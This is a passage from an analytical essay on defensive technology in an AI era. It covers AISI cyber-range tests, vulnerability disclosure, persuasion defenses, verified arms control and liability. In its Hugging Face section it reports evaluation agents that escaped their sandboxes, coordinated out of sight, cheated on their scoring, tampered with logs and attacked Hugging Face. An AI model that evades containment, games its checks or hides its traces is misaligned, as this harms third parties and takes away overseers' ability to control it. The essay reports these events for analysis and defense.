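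Both networks were easy targets, with planted weaknesses, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built a harder one, Zero Energy, which had stronger protections and no way in deliberately left open. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that building it took five months and that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. In December, AISI announced that two such models had succeeded.

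| Published in 2026 | Model | Network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
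| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

The test still favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest updates, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps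 likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

OpenAI had reached a similar judgment about GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. In September, Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi explains that the label refers to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without step-by-step human guidance.

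An outside test supports the direction of that judgment, though Astra failed many of the tasks. The security company Irregular gave Astra goals against real, current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at 63 percent of the easy tasks, up from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 30 percent of the medium ones, up from 15 percent.

Buterin expects attackers to do well at first, so this evidence doesn't refute him, but it does limit how long defenders have to catch up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the two strongest models of the spring then beat that trend. The estimates rest on few long tasks, so the exact rate is uncertain.

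### A head start for defenders

AI companies have tried to give defenders time by letting them use the strongest models first. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the initiative's size at more than $100 million. OpenAI runs two similar programs, Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

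The head start lasts until attackers can get an equally good model without safeguards. It ends at the latest when an open-weight model catches up, because anyone can download such a model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones in July 2026. On short tasks, the best open-weight model it tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, matched a closed model released four months earlier, and on simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months.

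Attacks using open-weight models may also be cheap. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

AISI cautioned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jumps of spring 2026. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, outperformed GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. If the four-to-seven-month gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects comparable models to become openly available in 2027.

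Early access fits awkwardly with d/acc because it gives defenders time but lets a few companies decide who counts as a defender. Buterin worries more about one actor getting far ahead than about openness, and he considers it increasingly risky to treat open-source AI as simply bad. But open release ends the defenders' head start, and those he most wants to help, such as local governments and volunteers, are less likely to be ready by then.

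### What defenders have done with the time

Models can find flaws for defenders. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. AISI also used several models to examine a copy of its own research platform for two weeks. The models found a previously unknown mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users, and AISI staff fixed it.

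Fixing flaws across the world's software has gone much more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 fixes (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, its dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 fixes (Anthropic 2026). The share with a known fix had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

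Seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. Seven months is the upper end of the head start that AISI estimated. Maintainers had received some of the remaining reports only recently. An attacker would also have to rediscover a flaw before using it, and many may be of little practical use. Still, these are only the flaws that somebody has already found and explained to maintainers, so they should be among the easiest to fix.

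The security company VulnCheck draws harsher conclusions in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Between September and November, the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

The comparison of 217 with 37,966 is probably unfair. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "candidates" as everything the AI flags before anyone has checked it, and the larger number appears to be a count of those. VulnCheck itself found 442 published vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

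VulnCheck's evidence about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six low-severity. More than 1,600 entries in the ledger were duplicates.

Other projects have similar problems. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, saw security reports and enquiries rise from about nine a month to roughly 70. Maintainers cannot ignore the new reports because many describe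 real flaws, unlike the earlier flood of worthless AI-written ones.

Critical open-source projects often have hardly anyone to maintain them. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a review of 23 such projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. The same public goods problem limits clean air and DNA screening.

Companies and governments have begun to pay for more of this work. At least five industry coalitions formed within a few months in 2026, and in July the American government launched Gold Eagle, a program to receive reports of flaws and speed up repairs. IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in common Java libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). They rewrite each fix for the older versions that companies still run, so nobody has to upgrade first. This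 addresses the installation delay, but at first only for paying customers. The companies have not published how severe the flaws are. *d/acc* would also push owners to install fixes by making them liable if their equipment is hijacked.

Haigh now advises organizations to patch within hours instead of days and to take offline any system they cannot patch or monitor. He says none of this advice is new. Buterin's long-run balance requires ordinary organizations to do what they have failed to do for decades, or AI to do it for them.

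### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious known test of defenses against AI agents in 2026 was accidental. In July, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate sandboxes as part of ExploitGym, an evaluation of its models' hacking skills. Some agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in his summary of the report that the agents had found a general way to cheat on the evaluation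 within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. It published its own investigation in August, on the same day as the independent one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

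The breach shows a risk in relying on sandboxes, as Buterin's thesis partly does. A sandbox that can contain a faulty photo viewer may not contain hundreds of capable agents that search for a way out for days and share what they learn. The breach also shows the value of defenders who do not depend on the AI's developer. Hugging Face disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and Hugging Face staff later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its logs. Since the agents had tried to tamper with logs during the evaluation, defenders need to keep their logs where an intruder cannot change them.

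Deterrence would have done little here, because nobody had decided to harm Hugging Face. The threat of penalties might have made OpenAI build stronger sandboxes, but it would not have influenced the agents, which were pursuing a better score. A secure system would have stopped them regardless of their goals.

### Attacks on real organizations

Actual breaches are a better measure of security than simulated ones, but AI's effect on them is difficult to isolate. According to ITPro, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. The totals combine attacks that used AI with attacks that did not, and the period they cover ended before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

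So far, attackers do not seem to have made much use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of its 442. This could mean that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, that owners patched them in time, or that nobody has noticed the other attacks.

Attacks that use AI can still do serious damage. In late November, one hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that on the fifth day, millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of the department's online services. The government had not said who was responsible.

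According to the NCSC's report, 88 percent of incidents at large organizations began in one of four ways. Attackers exploited public-facing applications, exploited remote-access services, misused valid accounts or sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving something away. Better code would help with the first two, but phishing targets people's judgment, and an attacker with a stolen password can log in even if the program has no flaws.

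### When the target is a person

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This matters because Buterin's answer to AI 2027 depends on the leading AI being unable to talk people out of defending themselves.

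The preprint compares AI with human persuaders. Buterin instead imagines a superintelligent persuader facing a person whose own, slightly weaker AI analyzes what the persuader says. If the assistant points out that a charity does not exist or that an argument leaves out half the evidence, the person may not need to match the persuader's skill. How well this works depends partly on what makes the persuader effective, because an assistant can check false claims fairly easily but will have more trouble with a message that is accurate, friendly and selective.

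Buterin describes existing tools as scattered pilot projects. One is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone and checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. He sees protection from scams as a natural market for testing such tools.

Even an accurate checker can be annoying to use. Suppose someone gets 1,000 messages a month, of which 10 are scams, and the checker catches 90 percent of the scams but wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest messages. Only nine of its about 29 warnings will be correct. A person who learns to ignore the warnings loses most of the protection.

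How much a checker helps also depends on how many people the attacker has to fool. Suppose 200 employees each get a phishing message and 5 percent would normally fall for it. A checker that stops nine in ten of these mistakes reduces the expected number of victims from ten to one. The chance that at least one person is fooled is still about 63 percent, and one stolen password may be enough to breach the company's network. An attacker who wants to swing an election usually has to fool many people, so reducing the share fooled from 5 percent to 0.5 percent could defeat the attempt. Personal AI is therefore a better defense for public opinion than for a company's network.

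The assistant must also be loyal to its user and almost as capable as the persuader. People who run an open-weight model on their own devices control it, but AISI found that such models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Its comparison does not show whether the gap in persuasion is similar. If it is, Buterin's "slightly less" capable analyzer would often be a generation behind the persuader.

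### Fact-checks across political lines

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, doesn't need everyone to have an assistant. Users write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and the system favors notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. In simplified form, it explains each rating as

rating = q + s × v.

Here v is the rater's viewpoint, s is the note's slant, and q is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for slant. The system infers v from past ratings, and in this example v is either +1 or −1.

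Suppose raters on one side give a partisan note 0.9 and raters on the other side give it 0.1. Its q is 0.5 and its slant is 0.4. If 90 of its 100 raters come from the side that likes it, its simple average is 0.82, higher than that of a neutral note that everyone rates 0.7. The system compares q instead, 0.5 against 0.7, and ranks the neutral note higher, so a party cannot win just by sending more supporters.

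This makes manipulation harder but not impossible. An AI that controlled many accounts could have half of them imitate one side and half the other for months, then have them all endorse a false note. The system is also little help when honest people on the two sides cannot agree, which is likely on the questions that divide them most. Its main strength is that no central authority decides what is true, so there is none to capture.

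Buterin's other remedy is a less uniform information system, in which people get their news and arguments from many separate places. He thinks the internet is already moving that way, if chaotically, as people leave the few big platforms. A lie that spreads widely in one forum may then fail in another with different members and moderators. This gives less protection against an AI that can easily write a different message for every forum.

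Fragmentation could also undermine Community Notes, which works only where people with opposing views rate the same posts. If each side moves to its own platform, fewer posts will be rated by both. Buterin's fallback of protecting at least the politicians, officials and key programmers avoids this difficulty. He argues that this may be enough if the most important decisions are made within a few years, and says many such people he has met already consult several AIs before deciding something. This is quicker to arrange than protecting the whole public, but everyone else has to trust that those few people have not been fooled.

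## Verified defense between rival states

An air filter or a software patch protects its owner without alarming anyone, but a country can often use the weapons that protect it to attack its neighbors. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used the term "security dilemma" to describe how many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even when all of them want only to be left alone. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, Britain saw it as a threat.

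The security dilemma limits what abundance can do, because two countries that don't want to conquer each other may still arm out of fear. Drexler accepts this in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, writing that abundance addresses motivation but not security, and that a lasting escape from the dilemma requires working defenses and evidence that rivals are not poised to strike.

### Jervis's two variables

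According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two things, one of which is whether offense or defense has the advantage. If a dollar spent on defense offsets more than a dollar of attacking forces, states can probably avoid an arms race. If it is also better to absorb a blow than to strike first, a crisis is less likely to turn into a war. Leaders' beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the facts. In 1914, most European leaders thought whoever attacked first would win quickly. Jervis argues that if they had known what trenches and machine guns could do, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

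The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fort's fixed guns can't be used in an invasion. Russia built its railroads with a wider gauge than its neighbors' so that an invader would have trouble using them. When states can protect themselves with such measures, peaceful governments can recognize one another, and an aggressor reveals itself by buying offensive weapons instead. Governments can also agree to ban weapons that are mainly useful for attack.

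| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | The dilemma remains, but all states may be able to feel secure at once |
| **Weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought most of history fit the top right cell of the table, because attacking was usually harder than defending and the armies and mobile guns that supplemented fortifications could also support an attack.

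Even an obviously defensive weapon can help an aggressor. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that fly within their range, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles covering the battlefield. In 1936, Germany's foreign minister predicted that once his country had fortified its western border, the states of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies, because France could no longer invade Germany to help them.

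### Drexler's route to defensive stability

Drexler wants to move the great powers to the bottom right of Jervis's table. He expects AI to let people design, build and deploy complicated systems quickly and in enormous numbers. States would use this capacity to mass-produce defensive systems, build limits into their weapons that rivals can check, and set up the necessary inspections.

With mass production, defense might work even where attacking is cheaper. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (Drexler, 2024) calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy on roughly the same scale. Suppose it takes five interceptors to stop one missile, and each interceptor costs as much as the missile. In an open race, the defender has to spend five times as much as the attacker to keep up. But if both countries agree to stop at 1,000 missiles and can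 confirm that neither has more, each needs only 5,000 interceptors, which a very rich country can afford.

The plan fails if anyone can secretly build more missiles, so it depends on a prohibition. Unlike in Bostrom's global governance, the rivals enforce the ban themselves. Each inspects the other and rearms if it finds cheating, so no world government has to disarm anybody.

Structured transparency is meant to make the inspections tolerable. Suppose two countries may each keep 10,000 interceptors with a range of up to 100 kilometers. Each wants to confirm the other's numbers and range, but neither wants to reveal where the interceptors are or how their radar works. A computer system that both have examined could read the complete records and report only whether they comply. Drexler's other tools cover the ways in which this could leak:

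- Limits on how often an inspector may ask matter because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one location among a million.
- Time windows can restrict access to old records, so that nobody learns where a weapon is now.
- Shared permissions stop either country from running a search alone.

He also notes that some uncertainty is stabilizing. A good agreement would keep the positions of missile submarines secret, for example, so that neither side is tempted to strike first.

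Rival states would also need a way to verify the verification system itself. Drexler answers that confidence can build from an imperfect base, and that AI systems with different biases can check one another's work. This is plausible if the systems' errors are independent, but less reassuring if they all share a flaw or if one government has tampered with their hardware.

### The payoff matrix

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler reduces the choice facing two great powers, A and B, to a table of payoffs. Each can cooperate by seeking defensive stability or try to dominate by seeking offensive superiority. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

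| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The gap between 95 and 100 is small because Drexler thinks a larger share of an enormous total adds little utility. He admits that these numbers may understate the joy of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred soil. He uses question marks because he believes nobody can confidently predict who would win an AI arms race.

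Drexler writes that states would cooperate if they had mutual confidence and made informed, rational choices. The numbers alone do not support this. If mutual rivalry is equally likely to bring 100 or −100, it is worth 0 on average. A state that seeks domination then gets 100 instead of 95 if the other side cooperates, and 0 instead of −100 if the other side also seeks domination. Seeking domination is better for each state whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual rivalry. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state has reason to seek domination even when it is certain that the other side will cooperate.

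Making rivalry more frightening does not solve it either, unless rivalry is made worse than defeat. The game then becomes what Jervis calls Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down.

Cooperation becomes possible if cheating might fail. The following illustration adds numbers that are not Drexler's. Suppose that secretly rearming against a cooperator succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise yields 0, so it is worth 90 on average. Let p be the chance that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating pays if

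95p − 100(1 − p) > 90p,

which requires p to be above 100/105, or about 95 percent. (This counts the victim's loss as 100 even when the rearmament fails. Counting it only when the rearmament succeeds barely changes the answer.) If defenses cut the victim's loss from 100 to 5, being 50 percent sure is enough.

| Average payoff from cheating a cooperator | Loss to the victim | Confidence needed to cooperate |
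|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | No level is enough |
| 100 | 5 | No level is enough |
| 90 | 100 | 95% |
| 90 | 5 | 50% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% |

Abundance reduces the temptation to cheat. If cooperation were worth only 60 instead of 95, a state would do better by cheating, for an average of 90, even against a completely trustworthy rival. But with abundance alone, each state must still be 95 percent sure that the other will cooperate, and few governments are that sure of their rivals. Defense reduces the fear of being cheated and, as the last row of the table shows, can also reduce the temptation to cheat, because protecting the victim usually makes an attack less profitable.

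Once cheating is worth less than 95, the game resembles the Stag Hunt, which Jervis takes from Rousseau. Hunters who all help trap a stag eat well, but each will chase a rabbit if he suspects that another is about to. Either mutual cooperation or mutual rivalry can then last, depending on what each side expects. Jervis considers the harm from being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

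With inspection, being 50 percent sure could again be enough, even with no new defenses. If inspectors caught half of all secret rearmament early enough to stop it, cheating would be worth 45 instead of 90, and the victim's average loss would fall from 100 to 50.

### Pressing a rival to cooperate

Drexler expects three obstacles even if mutual defense is feasible. A rival may not understand that it is feasible, its military may exist to win wars rather than to make them pointless, and it may fear that any concession will help the other side. Coercive cooperation uses pressure to overcome these obstacles. Drexler thinks that some analysts inside the rival government would agree with the goal, and that defense contractors would have a stake in it because they could build the new systems.

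His preference for warnings over threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A country that says it will defend its homeland is giving a warning, which others believe because it would obviously do so anyway. A country that says it will use nuclear weapons if an ally is attacked is making a threat, which others may doubt because carrying it out could be suicidal. Telling a rival that an AI arms race could destroy both countries is a warning, and it doesn't require anyone to promise a punishment.

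Jervis gives reasons to doubt that pressure will work. If a state cannot make continued rivalry the worst outcome for its opponent, the opponent can refuse to cooperate and will probably conclude that the state is aggressive. He suggests making cooperation safer for the opponent instead. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because it would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack. The equivalent in Drexler's setting would be for the leading power to give its rival defensive technology.

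Drexler infers hostile intent from a government's refusal, which is also risky because outsiders cannot easily tell whether that government understands that mutual defense is feasible. Even a government that understands this may refuse because it thinks the inspectors are spies. Jervis describes Secretary of State Dean Acheson telling the Senate in 1949 that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth." Acheson's remark did not allow for the possibility that the Soviet government was honestly afraid.

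When cooperation brings large gains, a country can extract concessions by threatening to end it. Charles de Gaulle got his way by threatening to break up the European Common Market, which his partners were unwilling to lose. A country in Drexler's arrangement might likewise threaten to leave unless it got a larger share. Good defenses would help its partners refuse, because they could survive the collapse of the deal.

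### Why the ABM Treaty limited defenses

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted their defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. Each could protect only two small areas, later reduced to one. Neither country could stop a nuclear attack, so each relied on being able to retaliate. That reasoning fits Jervis's theory, even though restricting defenses looks like the opposite of Drexler's proposal.

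Suppose two rival states have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, because 900 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100. Foreseeing this, the other side has reason to build more missiles or to strike before the shield is ready. For this reason, Jervis writes that offensive weapons provide the defense under nuclear deterrence. Some arms controllers who opposed shields for cities accepted them for missile fields, because shielding missiles protected the ability to retaliate.

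The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield for the whole country, later named Golden Dome. It would include interceptors in orbit and is meant to stop attacks from major powers as well as smaller ones. In the same order, Trump promised to guarantee America's ability to retaliate, so the country would keep the missiles that make a shield alarming to its rivals. China and Russia criticized the plan as destabilizing in a joint statement in May 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, which removed a legal barrier to answering a shield with more missiles.

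Golden Dome does not directly test Drexler's proposal, because it is one country's project and does not include mutual inspections. But it suggests that a government may want defenses long before it has an agreement that would reassure its rivals. Drexler's plan requires the agreement to come before the defenses, or at least at the same time.

The greatest danger probably comes halfway through the buildup of missile defenses. Two countries with perfect shields have little to fear from each other's missiles, and two countries with no shields can deter each other. But a country whose rival has a partial shield may have neither protection nor a reliable way to retaliate. Similarly, states in Bressler and colleagues' model do worst when defense has only a moderate advantage.

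### Weapons that an update can change

Drexler wants "precisely constrained" weapons, but he does not explain in detail what would keep the constraints in place. In the disarmament talks between the world wars, a committee of military experts proposed a physical test that classed weapons as purely defensive if they could not move under their own power, or could move only after a long delay. A modern interceptor drone might fail that test even if its software kept it on its own side of the border, because its owner could remove the restriction overnight.

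This would undo one of the main benefits that Jervis describes, which is the warning a state gets when an aggressor needs different weapons, cannot disguise them and takes a long time to acquire them. If the aggressor only has to install new software on drones it already owns, there may be no warning. Mass production makes the problem worse, since the rival would face a million converted weapons instead of a few hundred.

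Physical limits are more dependable. A drone that can fly only 20 kilometers poses little threat to a country 50 kilometers away. Its owner could move it closer by truck, but moving enough drones would take time, and satellites might detect the movement. Inspectors could also judge the whole force instead of each weapon. An army with a million short-range interceptors but no transport planes, tanks or bridging equipment would have trouble occupying territory. Judging the whole force works less well when the attacker wants to destroy its rival's power grid rather than hold territory.

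Factories pose the same problem as software. Drexler sees it as an advantage that investments in offensive weapons can later serve defense, because contractors and armies lose less by switching. But if a factory can switch from attack drones to interceptors in a week, it can probably switch back. An agreement would have to cover what factories are making as well as what armies have.

### Surviving the first months

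Drexler sketches the change in four stages. Analysts first study defensive systems and hold unofficial talks with counterparts in rival countries. Growing uncertainty about the arms race then forces leaders to reconsider their plans. Next, the rivals quickly deploy defenses together and check each other's progress. Finally, they settle into an arrangement in which old quarrels continue but no longer threaten anyone's survival. He thinks the change in military forces might take years rather than decades, and possibly only months.

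During those months, a country might see that its missiles were about to become useless. If it doubted its own shield would work, it would have the same reason to attack as Fearon's declining state. Drexler recognizes a version of this danger. If one power became confident of winning a decisive advantage, he writes, its adversary might consider a preemptive strike.

One of Jervis's remedies is to break a large exchange into small ones. Suppose the two countries in the earlier illustration divide their agreement into 20 equal steps, each with a twentieth of the original payoffs. They check on each other after every step, and each stops cooperating for good if the other has cheated. A country whose rival cheats immediately now loses 5 instead of 100. If it cheats on the first step itself, it gains an average of 4.5 but gives up everything that would have followed. Cooperating pays if

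95p − 5(1 − p) > 4.5p,

so it needs to be only about 5 percent sure of its rival, down from 95 percent.

A step-by-step shift to verified defense works only if no single step gives either side a decisive advantage and each side can detect cheating before taking the next step. A faster shift makes both conditions harder to meet. If the shift takes six months, inspectors have about nine days for each step. AI could help inspectors work faster, but it could also help a cheater do more damage in that time.

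The order of the steps matters too. Countries could begin with defenses against drones and cyberattacks and leave their nuclear missile submarines alone until the end. Jervis considered submarine missiles stabilizing because they were hard to find and, in his day, probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, which made them useful mainly for retaliation. Keeping them would give each side some insurance if the agreement failed. A shield that could stop every submarine missile would remove that insurance, so the last steps might require the most trust.

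### How well states could verify an agreement

Arms control is rare even without these complications. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe it as the exception when nations compete to develop weapons, partly because states are often reluctant to let others monitor them. New monitoring methods have sometimes changed what was politically possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of missile verification methods that helped bring about the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

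Harack and colleagues assessed which AI agreements states could verify. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers could train large models across many small data centers and that militaries would use AI for secret work.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
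| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Rules for computations in data centers | No | Yes |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

One scheme for data centers would add special-purpose hardware that records what the chips are doing. A separate data center that both countries had inspected would then check the records without revealing their contents. Chips are easier to monitor than algorithms or data because they are physical objects, and Buterin's proposed pause on computing relies on the same fact.

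The assessment is discouraging for Drexler because his plan depends on the kind of agreement in the last row. Weapons move around and are used for secret work, so their owners have strong reasons to keep inspectors away. Drexler might reply that much more advanced AI will make new kinds of inspection possible, and Harack and colleagues did avoid relying on speculative advances. But part of the obstacle is political, and better technology may not remove it.

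Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that better technology could make agreement harder. He considers a hypothetical deal in which the United States and China declare large AI training runs in advance. To check compliance, each would collect data on how the other uses its chips. A powerful AI could combine that data with satellite images, hiring records and power consumption to work out how a laboratory schedules its experiments. The laboratory's government would then share less, leaving more doubt about whether it was complying. Domestic opponents of the deal could use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which would again increase the fear of spying.

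Daley proposes a remedy close to structured transparency. His system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what inspectors have collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of this kind in six limited tasks, but he says nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Timing is also critical, because a warning is not useful if monitors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

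States must also decide how much doubt to accept, because technology cannot settle that question. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

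AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could slow AI development without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This simpler approach might be available sooner because it would not require new hardware, but it would expose far more secrets than a narrow automated check, so fear of spying would be an obstacle. It might suit companies better than armies, which have more to hide from a foreign auditor.

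Governments could start developing verification methods before they agree on any limits. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research. The think tank IFP has recommended using the US-China dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. As a precedent for such early work, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Daley thinks there will not be that much time for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, starting with national or unofficial exercises. If Drexler's transition took only months, most of that testing would have to be finished before the transition began.

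## Liability and insurance instead of prohibition

Inspections and interceptors deal with states that might attack on purpose, but a company or laboratory is more likely to cause harm as a side effect of something useful. Instead of banning the activity, a government can allow it and make whoever carries it out pay for the damage. This raises the cost C in the inequality p × G > C without requiring a list of forbidden acts.

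Suppose a laboratory could have an accident that does $100 million of damage, and that spending on precautions makes the accident less likely. The table shows that spending plus the damages the laboratory expects to pay. The last column is for a laboratory that has only $20 million to pay with.

| Spending on precautions | Chance of an accident | Expected total if it can pay in full | Expected total if it has only $20 million |
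|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $10 million | $2 million |
| $2 million | 5% | $7 million | $3 million |
| $5 million | 1% | $6 million | $5.2 million |
| $8 million | 0.5% | $8.5 million | $8.1 million |

A laboratory that can pay in full does best by spending $5 million on precautions. This is also best for society because it minimizes the combined cost of precautions and expected damage. Nobody has to tell the laboratory which precautions to buy. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) gives the general rule that an actor that pays for all the harm it causes will choose the spending x that minimizes x + p(x) × h, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm.

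This rule assumes strict liability, under which the actor pays whether or not it was careful. Courts more often apply negligence, under which the actor pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Negligence is harder for courts to apply because they have to work out the right precautions themselves. It also lets a careful actor carry out a dangerous activity too often, since the actor does not pay for the accidents that still happen. American law reserves strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples, and he argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs with them.

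### Who would pay under Buterin's scheme

Buterin likes liability because lawmakers don't have to predict what dangerous AI will look like. *d/acc* contrasts it with SB 1047, a Californian bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model about as good as the leading ones for about $6 million. Liability for harm would apply to a model regardless of how much it cost to train.

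He considers four parties who could be liable:

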